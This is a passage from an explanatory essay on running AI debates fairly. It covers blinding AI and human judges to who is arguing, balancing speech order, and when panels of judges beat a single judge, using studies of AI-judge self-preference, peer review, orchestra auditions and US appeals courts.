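| Other judges' verdicts | Judges | Copying |
| Who gains from the outcome | Judges | Favoring one's own side |
| The judge's identity and beliefs | Debaters | Arguments tailored to the judge |
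| The identity of the people in the dispute | Judges | Prejudice for or against them |

### Hiding who is arguing

AI judges react strongly to the author's name on a text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), three AI models wrote blog posts on ten subjects and then picked the best post on each. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred its own posts 60% of the time when they carried its name, but 18% of the time when the researchers labelled them as Gemini's. The study was small, and real names carry reputations, so we can't tell whether Claude was favoring itself or a name it rated highly.

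Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the two. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose 20 sentences from a list of 200 as ingredients for a story. The same models then rated the selections out of 7. Because the models hadn't written the sentences, writing style couldn't reveal which model had made a selection.

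Without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average, but other judges tended to like the same selections. The models' preference for their own work disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. It came back when the researchers added labels, some of them false. Judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another language model's, and the difference was in the same direction for all ten judges. Labels also affected ratings of research proposals, but the "own" label slightly lowered their feasibility scores.

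Judges can learn debaters' names from details that organisers overlook. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that AI judges scored the same text differently depending on its filename. The lasting effect was a small preference for human authors over AI ones, and texts without an informative label often did worse than either. Organisers should therefore give both debaters equally neutral labels rather than remove only one debater's name.

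A judge may prefer models related to it even when the debaters' names are hidden. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle risks to children, used Claude, Gemini and GPT models as judges and found them modestly more lenient towards their own families. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a study of 20 judges in which eight favored their own answers and nine disfavored them. If both debaters are copies of the same model, as in many debate experiments, such a preference can't help either side. When different models debate, organisers can choose a judge that is related to neither.

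Debaters can also be blind to one another's identity. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied discussions in which copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. There is no separate judge, so each copy is both debater and judge. Suppose a copy disagrees with a peer. Let a be the weight it puts on its own answer and b the weight it puts on the peer's, before the labels "self" and "peer" add w_self and w_peer. In the researchers' model, the probability of switching to the peer's answer minus the probability of keeping its own is

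[(b − a) + (w_peer − w_self)] / T,

where T is the total weight on all possible answers. The first bracket reflects what the copy believes and the second reflects only the labels. Without labels, the copy can't tell which answer is its own, so the second bracket should be zero.

The experiments fit this fairly well. On medical questions, one version of the Qwen model switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, although the peer was another copy of the same model. Without labels, it switched in 51% and kept its own answer in 49%. It abandoned right answers for wrong ones 64.3% less often, but also corrected its own mistakes 14.9% less often. If each kind of disagreement is equally common, removing the labels prevents more errors than it adds, unless corrections were originally more than four times as frequent as wrong switches.

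### The order of the speeches

Organisers usually can't hide the order of the speeches, because the judge has to read one side first, but they can balance it by showing each debate in both orders.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges for order bias by showing them each pair of chatbot answers in both orders. A judge with no order bias would pick the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of that, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.8 points away and GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away. The worst judge, a small model called Qwen 3 8B, was 19.2 points away. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have affected those models' results.

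Repeating a judgment with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly reliable on repeated readings because it made the same mistake each time. A judge can also change many verdicts when the answers are swapped and still look balanced overall, if some changes favor the first position and others the second. Swapping the answers changed 9% of the median judge's verdicts on one set of questions and 17% on a harder set.

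Order effects vary with the task as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from balance in Norman and colleagues' test. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries in both orders, it picked whichever came second both times in 794 cases, and whichever came first both times in only one. Organisers therefore need to test their judge on debates like the ones it will decide.

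Taking turns adds a further problem in debates, because the last speaker can answer the opponent without being answered. The second speaker's advantage in Carro and colleagues' debates on moral dilemmas was significant in five of the six pairings of models. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and speaking simultaneously. These results are compatible, because the effects of speaking order can cancel out in average accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the correct side speaks second and 70% when it speaks first. If each happens equally often, the judge's accuracy is 75%, the same as that of an unbiased judge who is right 75% of the time in either order.

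The same reasoning explains why Kenton and colleagues think randomising the order is enough. Judging in both orders doubled the number of judgements without significantly improving average accuracy. That is good advice for developers who average over thousands of debates, but not for deciding a single case. Suppose a judge puts the probability that the wife should be told at 58% when the argument for telling her comes first and 46% when it comes second. If the order is random, chance decides whether she gets a warning. Averaging the two gives 52%, which shows that the case is close, and the organisers could then ask for another opinion.

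If the debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously, organisers can test whether the order affects a judge's verdict by rearranging the transcript. If the debaters took turns, the replies would stop making sense when rearranged, so organisers have to run a new debate with the other side opening. The verdict may then change because the arguments did, which makes simultaneous speeches better for this test. An AI judge can read both orders without any memory of the first, but people remember what they have read, so different human judges should read each order.

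Swapping the speeches doesn't correct for a difference in skill between the debaters, so Carro and colleagues also had the debaters in their simultaneous debates exchange answers and argue again.

### Other verdicts, interests and the judge's identity

Judges may copy one another's votes if they can see them. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested AI judges with misleading cues, including appeals to authority and to majority opinion. Every model was right less than 91% of the time under at least one kind of cue, and one, DeepSeek-V3, was right only 50.5% of the time when the cue appealed to authority. Keeping votes secret until every judge has decided is easy, and the judges can still discuss the case later.

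People also judge differently when they know whose side they are on. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defence.

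In an AI debate, the judge should not know which company's model is arguing for which side, or which verdict the organisers would like. But some interests can't be hidden from the judge. If the debate is about whether a doctor should reveal a secret, a judge who works for the doctor's hospital knows that it could be sued if the doctor does, so the organisers would have to choose someone else.

Organisers can also hide the judge's name, politics and starting opinion from the debaters, although the judge's questions may still reveal them. But debaters can't correct a judge's mistaken beliefs if they don't know about them. As a compromise, a judge could state factual beliefs, such as how easily they think the infection spreads, without saying which answer they favour.

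### How D3 combines several kinds of blinding

Bandi and Harrasse (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models through Iterative Debates*, describe a system now called D3, which runs a kind of trial to decide which of two AI-written answers is better. In its longer version, the trial works like this:

1. One AI advocate argues for each answer, and neither advocate's identity appears in the transcript.
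2. An AI judge scores both sides on six criteria, such as accuracy and depth, and gives them feedback.
3. The advocates revise their arguments, and the debate continues until the scores settle or the budget runs out.
4. AI jurors read the transcript and vote separately. They have different personas, such as a retired ethics professor and a business owner, but all run on the same underlying model.
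5. The majority wins, and the judge's score breaks ties.

The advocates get feedback from the judge but not from the jurors who decide, so they learn more about the judge's tastes than about the jurors'. However, the jurors' transcript includes the judge's scores and feedback, so they can all follow the judge's opinion even though they can't see one another's votes. Removing the scores and feedback from the jurors' copy would easily fix this.

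When the two answers swapped places, the verdict stayed the same 81.7% of the time at first, and 94.8% of the time after the researchers added more jurors and personas. This is useful evidence for the system, but it doesn't show whether hiding the advocates' identities helps, because no experiment compared named advocates with anonymous ones. An organiser could test this by making copies of the same transcripts and adding names to half of them.

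### What blinding has achieved among people

Researchers have tested anonymity most thoroughly in peer review, where experts recommend whether to publish a paper. *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) studied 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. Two reviewers of each paper saw the authors' names and two did not. Seeing the names raised the odds of a favorable recommendation by 63% for papers with a famous author, 58% for papers from top universities, and about 100% for papers from top companies.

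This doesn't prove that the anonymous reviews were better, since famous authors may write better papers in ways that a reviewer can miss. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) kept quality constant by sending reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the co-author's name. These differences are large, but they come from one paper with an unusually famous author.

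Anonymity does not seem to make people read more carefully. In *Does Masking Author Identity Improve Peer Review Quality?* (1998), Justice and colleagues report a trial at several medical journals in which hiding authors' identities did not clearly improve the reviews. Blinding should therefore keep a judge from being influenced by who the debaters are, but not make the judge better at following the argument.

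The best-known example of blinding, the orchestra audition held behind a screen, is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. American orchestras increasingly used screens from the 1970s. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) used old audition records to study the effect on women. It is often cited for finding that the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50%.

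That figure comes from comparing the same musicians' results in auditions with and without a screen. In the simple averages, women did worse relative to men when there was a screen. Goldin and Rouse suggest this was because screens attracted more women who were not among the very best players. This is plausible, and comparing each musician with herself is a sensible way to deal with it, but it leaves far fewer cases. Goldin and Rouse acknowledge that some of their estimates are very imprecise and that the screen seemed to hurt women in semifinals. The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in 2019 that the data were too noisy to support the strong claims people made about them. The study is consistent with a large benefit for women but doesn't establish one.

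### When hiding information makes verdicts worse

Blinding fails when people or AI systems guess what the organisers have hidden. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2018), Le Goues and colleagues asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to guess who had written the papers. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess, so anonymity mostly worked. AI debaters may be easier to identify, since a judge can read many examples of each model's writing. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, ten models only selected sentences and wrote nothing, yet a simple program identified the model from its selection 50.7% of the time. The judges didn't seem to use these clues.

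Organisers could have another AI model rewrite both sides' arguments in the same style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that this reduced judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half in one study. But the rewriter might change "may spread" to "spreads", or improve a weak argument, so each debater should approve the new version before the judge sees it.

A more serious drawback of hiding a debater's identity is that the judge can't use the debater's record, which can be useful evidence. Suppose the debater for silence quotes a statistic that the judge can't check and thinks is 50% likely to be true. Both an honest debater and a known fabricator would quote it if it were true. If it were false, the honest debater would quote it by mistake 10% of the time and the fabricator would quote it 80% of the time. The probability that the statistic is true should then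 be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, if the honest debater quotes it, but only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56%, if the fabricator does.

A debater's record has to cover invented facts rather than lost debates, because a debater assigned the wrong answer should lose. The record is also little help with moral arguments, because a judge can assess a known liar's point about the value of promises without trusting the liar.

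Organisers can keep most of the benefits of both blinding judges and informing them by revealing information in stages, as some forensic laboratories do. The judge first writes down a verdict without knowing who the debaters are, then sees their records for accuracy and may change the verdict if they give a reason. Anyone can then see how much the records mattered. More simply, organisers can check quotations and statistics themselves and exclude debaters who invent them.

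### The doctor's case with the parties masked and reversed

Hiding the identities of the people in a dispute is harder, because who they are may be part of the moral argument. The most anonymous version of the doctor's case would read: "A has promised to keep B's secret. The secret puts C in danger. May A tell C?" This removes any prejudice about husbands, wives or doctors. But it also hides that A is a doctor, whose patients may stay away if doctors reveal secrets, and that C is married to B and so may have a special claim to know. Ana and Chloe might agree about this version only because it is no longer the original dispute.

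A narrower mask would remove names, nationalities and sexes but keep words like "doctor", "patient" and "spouse". The organisers could ask people on both sides which details should not count, and mask only the ones both sides agree on.

They can also reverse the parties, so that the wife has the infection and her husband doesn't know. To keep everything else the same, they should edit the existing speeches instead of running a new debate. They should also leave the wife's pregnancy out of every version, since the reversal would otherwise make the pregnant person the patient instead of the person at risk. Suppose Ben gives these probabilities that the doctor may tell (the numbers are invented).

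| Version | Argument for telling comes first | Argument for telling comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife at risk | 66% | 74% | 70% |
| Husband at risk | 44% | 52% | 48% |
| Sexes masked | 58% | 66% | 62% |

Ben gives telling 8 more points when he reads the argument for it second. The order never changes his verdict on the wife, but it determines whether the husband gets a warning. Reversing the parties has a much larger effect of 22 points. Ben can't treat wives and husbands differently in the masked version, but the reversed version is needed to show that he otherwise would.

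The organisers should then ask Ben for his reason. He might say that the infection is more dangerous for women, which the debaters could check and argue about. If that is true, masking the sexes hid a relevant fact. If Ben has no such reason, he may have been assuming that wives need more protection than husbands, and the masked verdict is the better one to use.

An AI judge could read all six versions separately. A human judge like Ben would notice the trick, so the organisers would have to give each version to different people and compare the groups. If 70% of judges would let the doctor tell a wife and 48% would let the doctor tell a husband, about 75 judges per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. The comparison would show that the judges as a group treated wives and husbands differently, but not which judges did so.

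## When does a panel beat a single judge?

Blinding can stop Ben from treating wives and husbands differently, but it can't settle whether Ana or Chloe should decide the doctor's case. The obvious remedy is to let both of them vote, along with several others. The majority might be right more often than one judge, and the verdict might depend less on which judges the organisers assigned. A panel can provide the second benefit even when the case has no correct answer for the majority to find.

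### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher who published a theorem about group decisions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it covers a choice between two options, one of them correct, and makes these assumptions:

- Each judge is right with the same probability p, which is above one half.
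- The judges' errors are independent, so learning that one judge is right tells you nothing about the others.
- The majority decides. (An odd number of judges, n, avoids ties.)

The probability that the majority is right is then

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n.

Suppose three judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With seven judges, the majority is right 71.0% of the time. It takes about 65 judges to reach 95%, and the probability approaches 100% as the panel grows.

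Adding two judges to a panel changes the verdict only if the panel was split by a single vote and both new judges side with the minority. If each judge is independently right with probability p, the majority in such a split is also right with probability p. The new judges then correct a wrong verdict with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)². When each judge is right 60% of the time, these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so the new judges help more often than they do harm.

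If each judge is right only 40% of the time, adding judges turns a right verdict wrong more often than it corrects a wrong one. A panel of three reaches the right verdict 35.2% of the time and a panel of seven only 29.0%, so a single judge is better.

### Panels and shared bias

The same calculation shows that a panel can amplify a bias that all its members share. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, rhetorical devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. In a hypothetical debate, each of nine independent judges has a 50% chance of choosing either side. If one debater's rhetoric raises the chance of choosing that debater's side to 58.6%, the majority chooses it about 70% of the time, a shift of about 20 points instead of 8.6. With 25 judges, the majority would choose it about 81% of the time.

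A panel reduces the effect of rhetoric when the case is clear. Suppose each judge would pick the better side 80% of the time, and the other side's rhetoric lowers this to 71.4%. The accuracy of a majority vote among nine judges then falls from 98% to 92%, a drop of 6 points compared with 8.6 for a single judge. This is not very reassuring for moral debates, because people are most likely to want a debate about a dilemma when opinion is fairly evenly divided.

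### Why judges who never meet make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic of Condorcet's assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that secret voting doesn't guarantee it, even if it stops judges from influencing one another, because votes also have common causes. Judges see the same evidence, share a language and concepts, and may all be sitting in the same hot room.

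Judges on a panel may make the same mistake, most obviously because they all read the same debate. If the debater arguing for telling the wife forgets to mention her pregnancy, every judge may overlook it.

Suppose 70% of debates are clear and 30% are misleading. Each judge is right 75% of the time after a clear debate and 25% of the time after a misleading one, or 60% overall. A majority of seven is right after 93% of the clear debates but only 7% of the misleading ones. That is 67% overall, compared with 71% if each judge had the same 60% accuracy but their errors were independent. Adding more judges can't raise the panel's accuracy above 70%, the share of debates that are clear.

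Organisers could run the debate several times and give each judge a different transcript. If some transcripts mislead only because a debater happened to leave something out, the judges' errors would become independent and the panel of seven would be right 71% of the time. Using different transcripts would help much less if the wrong answer to this question were easier to argue for.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

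The variance formula from *SLMJury* gives a simple way to measure the damage from shared errors. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel's average vote varies as much as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

fully independent judges. This is the panel's number of *effective votes*. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Average correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
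|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The formula is an approximation that works best when all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. It measures how much the panel's average varies, not whether the judges are right.

The last row comes from a real panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI judges from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.18 effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31).

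The majority of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous verdict from a panel of AI judges is much weaker evidence than it looks.

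Results were similar on other tasks. The panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes on two more sets of language questions, and 1.99 when choosing the better of two chatbot answers. The best single judge beat the panel on all three tasks. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.94, perhaps because they reason in similar ways.

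Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent either. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different ones, and Claude and Gemini had the most correlated errors of any pair (0.60). Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. I think this comparison with AI judges is biased in favor of people, because the answer key was the most common human answer. If most people made the same mistake about a pair of sentences, it was counted as the correct answer, and AI judges that avoided it were marked wrong.

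*SLMJury* found an equally small benefit. The researchers tested all ten possible panels of three drawn from their five most accurate small models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference of 0.06 points that could easily be chance. The worst panel scored 88.82%, lower than the best single judge. If the best panel's members had made mistakes independently, the panel would have been right about 97% of the time. The researchers attribute the shortfall to shared mistakes. But the judges were given the correct answer and only had to check a student's solution against it, which is very different from weighing two arguments.

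### Is the best judge the right comparison?

Both studies compare the panel with its best member, and the researchers could identify that member only because they had an answer key. Organisers of a moral debate have no answer key and don't know who their best judge is, so a comparison with a typical judge is more useful to them. Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, 4.5 points less than the panel.

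Where organisers do know who is best, adding weaker judges can make the verdict worse, even if the judges' errors are independent. Shapley and Grofman give the example of two judges who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, so either strong judge would do better alone. If each strong judge's vote counted three times, the panel would be right 92.7% of the time.

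Weaker judges can also help. As Feld and Grofman, in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, point out, a group can beat its best member even when everyone else in it is less accurate. Suppose an expert is right with probability P, and two colleagues are each right with probability p. The colleagues change the verdict only when both disagree with the expert, so adding them improves accuracy if

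p²(1 − P) > (1 − p)²P.

If the expert is right 90% of the time, the colleagues have to be right more than 75% of the time for the panel to do better. If the expert is right 70% of the time, about 61% is enough. For the factual parts of the doctor's case, such as how easily the infection spreads, organisers could therefore do better with one specialist than with a panel of people who know little about medicine.

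### What if nobody agrees on the right answer?

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe the existence of an objectively correct option as the main metaphysical assumption of Condorcet's theorem, and many people doubt that moral questions have an objectively correct answer. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem doesn't need moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. It only needs something to make one answer correct before the panel starts its work, which could be a fact about the society the judges come from.

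If there is a moral truth about what the doctor should do, a larger panel is more likely to find it only if each judge is more likely than not to be right. Nobody can check whether the judges are that reliable without an answer key.

A more modest option is to count as correct whatever most judges in the pool would decide after reading the debate. The theorem then describes how often a random sample of judges agrees with the pool's majority. If 60% of a large pool would let the doctor tell the wife, a judge drawn at random agrees with the majority 60% of the time, and a panel of seven does so 71.0% of the time. Drawing the judges at random makes their votes independent. Shared influences no longer undermine the calculation, because they are already reflected in the pool's majority view.

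This is enough to show how a panel makes a verdict depend less on which judges are drawn. In the earlier example, two wives in identical positions had their cases sent to different judges. The table gives the chance that two separately drawn panels would reach opposite verdicts on those cases.

| Division of opinion in the pool | 1 judge | 3 judges | 7 judges | 25 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 48% | 46% | 41% | 26% |
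| 70% to 30% | 42% | 34% | 22% | 3% |
| 80% to 20% | 32% | 19% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

When four fifths of the judges in the pool agree, panels of seven treat the two wives alike nearly every time. When the pool is split 60 to 40, even panels of 25 would treat them differently in about a quarter of cases. Small panels therefore help least in the closest disputes, where the choice of judge matters most.

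Panels gain this consistency by returning the minority's verdict less often. If 40% of the pool would decide against telling the wife, a single judge drawn at random gives that verdict 40% of the time, a panel of seven 29% of the time, and a panel of 25 15% of the time.

A panel's verdict still depends on the pool its judges come from. If the organisers recruited from hospital staff, of whom only 40% would let the doctor tell, a panel of seven would allow it 29% of the time instead of 71%, even though the arguments were the same and no judge had changed their mind. A larger panel would reach the hospital staff's majority view more reliably.

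### Panels of American appeal judges

The best real-world evidence on how much a panel's verdict depends on its members comes from the US federal courts of appeals. Panels of three judges, assigned more or less at random, hear most cases there. Researchers use the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough guide to the judge's values.

*Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) analysed 4,958 published decisions on contested subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental rules. It classed each ruling as liberal or conservative. For example, a ruling for an employee who alleged sex discrimination counted as liberal.

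| Who appointed the three judges | Liberal rulings |
|---|---|
| Republican presidents only | 34% |
| Republicans two, Democrats one | 39% |
| Democrats two, Republicans one | 50% |
| Democratic presidents only | 61% |

Individually, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%, a gap of 13 points. The gap was 27 points between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels. If judges had voted independently at those average rates, majority voting would have widened the gap to only about 19 points. Much of the remaining 8 points or so may come from like-minded judges pushing one another further, an explanation Sunstein and colleagues consider likely.

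Seating judges from both parties on a panel reduces this effect. The two kinds of mixed panel differed by 11 points rather than 27. If half of all judges came from each party, about a quarter of randomly drawn panels would have judges from only one party, and a rule requiring mixed panels would prevent this.

Sunstein and colleagues expected a judge's political party to matter much less outside contested subjects. Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, two former chief judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, had argued that it was irrelevant to most appeals. Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, tested these claims on about 670,000 cases from 1985 to 2020, including the routine ones that earlier researchers had mostly left out. The parties of a panel's judges helped predict the outcome in types of case that made up over 90% of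 the total.

In disputes between unequal parties, such as a prisoner and the prison authorities, replacing a panel of three Republican appointees with three Democratic ones raised the weaker side's odds of winning by 55%. If the weaker side would otherwise win 10% of the time, it would win about 15% with the Democratic panel. Most outcomes would stay the same, and Cohen stresses that law and facts also matter.

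The judges' politics may have mattered even though most of these decisions were unanimous. Three judges from the same party may agree because they share a leaning, and a judge who disagrees may not think a dissent worth the trouble.

Panels also seem to respond to who made the decision they are reviewing. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2025) examined over 400,000 appeals. In published cases since 2000, panels of three Democratic appointees were about 13 percentage points more likely than panels of three Republican appointees to overturn a Republican-appointed trial judge. When a Democrat had appointed the trial judge, the gap was less than half as large. The pattern also appeared in cases with no obvious political content, so the researchers think loyalty to one's own side is part of the explanation. Hiding the trial judge's name might reduce this effect.

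The court data can show that a verdict depends on who sits on the panel, but none of these studies shows which panels decide better. Cohen takes no view on whether Democratic appointees protect weaker parties too much or Republican appointees protect them too little. The law professor Kim notes that it is hard to test whether judges decide better in panels when people disagree about what makes a decision better.

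Mixed panels may also help least with the most purely moral questions. Sunstein and colleagues found that on abortion and capital punishment, Democratic and Republican appointees voted differently, but their colleagues' party made no significant difference to their votes. In abortion cases, Democratic appointees took the pro-choice side 70% of the time and Republican appointees 49%. The study had only 101 abortion cases and 181 capital punishment cases, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, judges may be less willing to go along with colleagues on questions where they have strong convictions.

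On other subjects, a single judge from the other party did seem to moderate a panel, even though the other two could outvote them. According to Cohen, a lone Republican appointee had a stronger effect on two Democratic colleagues than a lone Democratic appointee had on two Republican ones. The lone judge may persuade the others, or the others may soften their ruling to avoid a public dissent. Organisers of an AI debate can't expect either effect if their judges vote separately and never talk. If Chloe sat with two judges who thought like Ana, they would outvote her whenever she disagreed with them.

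## Should panel members discuss before they vote?

Discussion would let Chloe try to persuade two judges who think like Ana. She might have noticed that a debater's statistic came from hospital wards rather than homes, which the other two missed. But she might also give in just because she is outnumbered. The panel would then report a unanimous verdict even though she still disagreed.

### How talking can make groups more accurate

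*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested discussion on 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Afterwards, people could revise their own answers.

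The average of four groups' answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Revising answers to the questions nobody had discussed reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, rather than averaging their numbers or following whoever sounded most confident.

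However, a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers. The advantage appeared only when the researchers combined the answers of at least three groups. Discussion reduced the error that people shared, but it also made answers more alike within each group and more different between groups.

These effects can cancel out. Suppose people guess 40 metres too low on average, and the average guesses of groups of five vary around that error with a standard deviation of 30 metres. The typical error of one group is then √(40² + 30²) = 50 metres. If discussion cuts the shared error to 30 metres but raises the standard deviation to 40, one group's typical error is still 50 metres. Averaging four groups halves the standard deviation, so the typical error falls to about 43 metres without discussion and 36 metres with it.

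If organisers send each moral dispute to only one panel, the extra variation would not be averaged out. Two wives in the same position might then be more likely to receive opposite verdicts than if the judges had voted without discussion. Several small panels that talk separately would be safer, though they cost more. Navajas and colleagues also limit their conclusion to general knowledge, where people can easily tell whether an answer is right.

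### Why talking might add nothing

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical model of AI systems that discuss a question and revise their beliefs. In the model, a system's belief in the right answer changes from round to round, but its expected value stays the same, which makes it a martingale. For example, a judge who is 60% sure of the right answer might be equally likely to end up at 80% or 40%, depending on what the others say, so the average is still 60%. According to the model, groups do better than individuals mainly because they take a majority vote.

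This result depends on right answers being no more persuasive than wrong ones. If good reasons tend to win, discussion helps because it moves beliefs towards the truth. Experiments are needed to test whether good reasons do tend to win.

Conformity is less harmful to a majority verdict than it sounds. If Chloe gives in to Ana and Ben, the panel reaches the same verdict by three votes to none instead of two to one, though the organisers no longer see that the case was close. The verdict gets worse only if members of a correct majority switch, or if the first person to speak changes how others vote.

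### When people judge AI debates together

Carro and colleagues ran the main test of panels in AI debate in 2026, with 507 people recruited online. The test covered ten technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that people have, or have not, built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose correctly.

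The judges then chose between two more specific statements. For example, they had to decide whether the American government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or funded some research and lost interest. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

The table shows the share of correct answers at each stage, counted by group for the two kinds of voting and by person in the other rows.

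| Procedure | Number | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | No discussion |
| Majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI judges | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

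Among the single judges, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. Accuracy rose most among those who started with the mistaken general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the correct belief. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the judges were still only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. When the researchers asked other judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered, 58.4% were right, which could be due to chance.

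With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The gap between debate and consultancy is less certain than it looks, because the consultancy judges started out more accurate, the final scores differ by only about 9 points, and both groups were fairly small.

Voting produced the highest scores, but the panels were artificial. The researchers took individual verdicts from people who had read the same debate, sorted them into groups of three and counted the votes. This is a reasonable way to study secret ballots, since the judges had not yet spoken to one another. But it makes the comparison with single judges harder to interpret, because the groups also include people from the two discussion experiments.

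Across all three experiments, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after the debate. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of three such judges would be right 62.8% of the time if they made their mistakes independently. The majority was right in 45 of 72 groups (62.5%), which is close to the prediction, but with so few groups the margin of error is about 11 points. Weighting votes by confidence gave 47 correct groups, too small a difference to show that it works better.

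Members' initial beliefs mattered much more than the voting rule. After the debate, majority voting was right in 83.3% of the groups where most members had started with the correct general belief, and in 41.7% of those where most had started with the mistaken one.

In the discussion experiment, two to four people met in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, but they didn't have to agree on an answer. Only 13 of the 127 people changed their answer during the chat, six to the right one and seven to the wrong one.

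These results suggest that a short chat after a debate changed very few minds. The judges had already read six speeches on the question, so the others may have had little to add. The results don't show that voting beats discussion, because the 62.5% for voting is the share of groups that were right, while the 62.2% after discussion is the share of individuals. The researchers don't report how often a majority in each chat was right.

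The chat raised people's average confidence from 66 to 71 out of 100. In the debate and discussion experiments, about 61% of all judges were right, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75 before any discussion. Organisers who want to give confident judges more weight should therefore record confidence before the judges talk.

### Panels of AI judges

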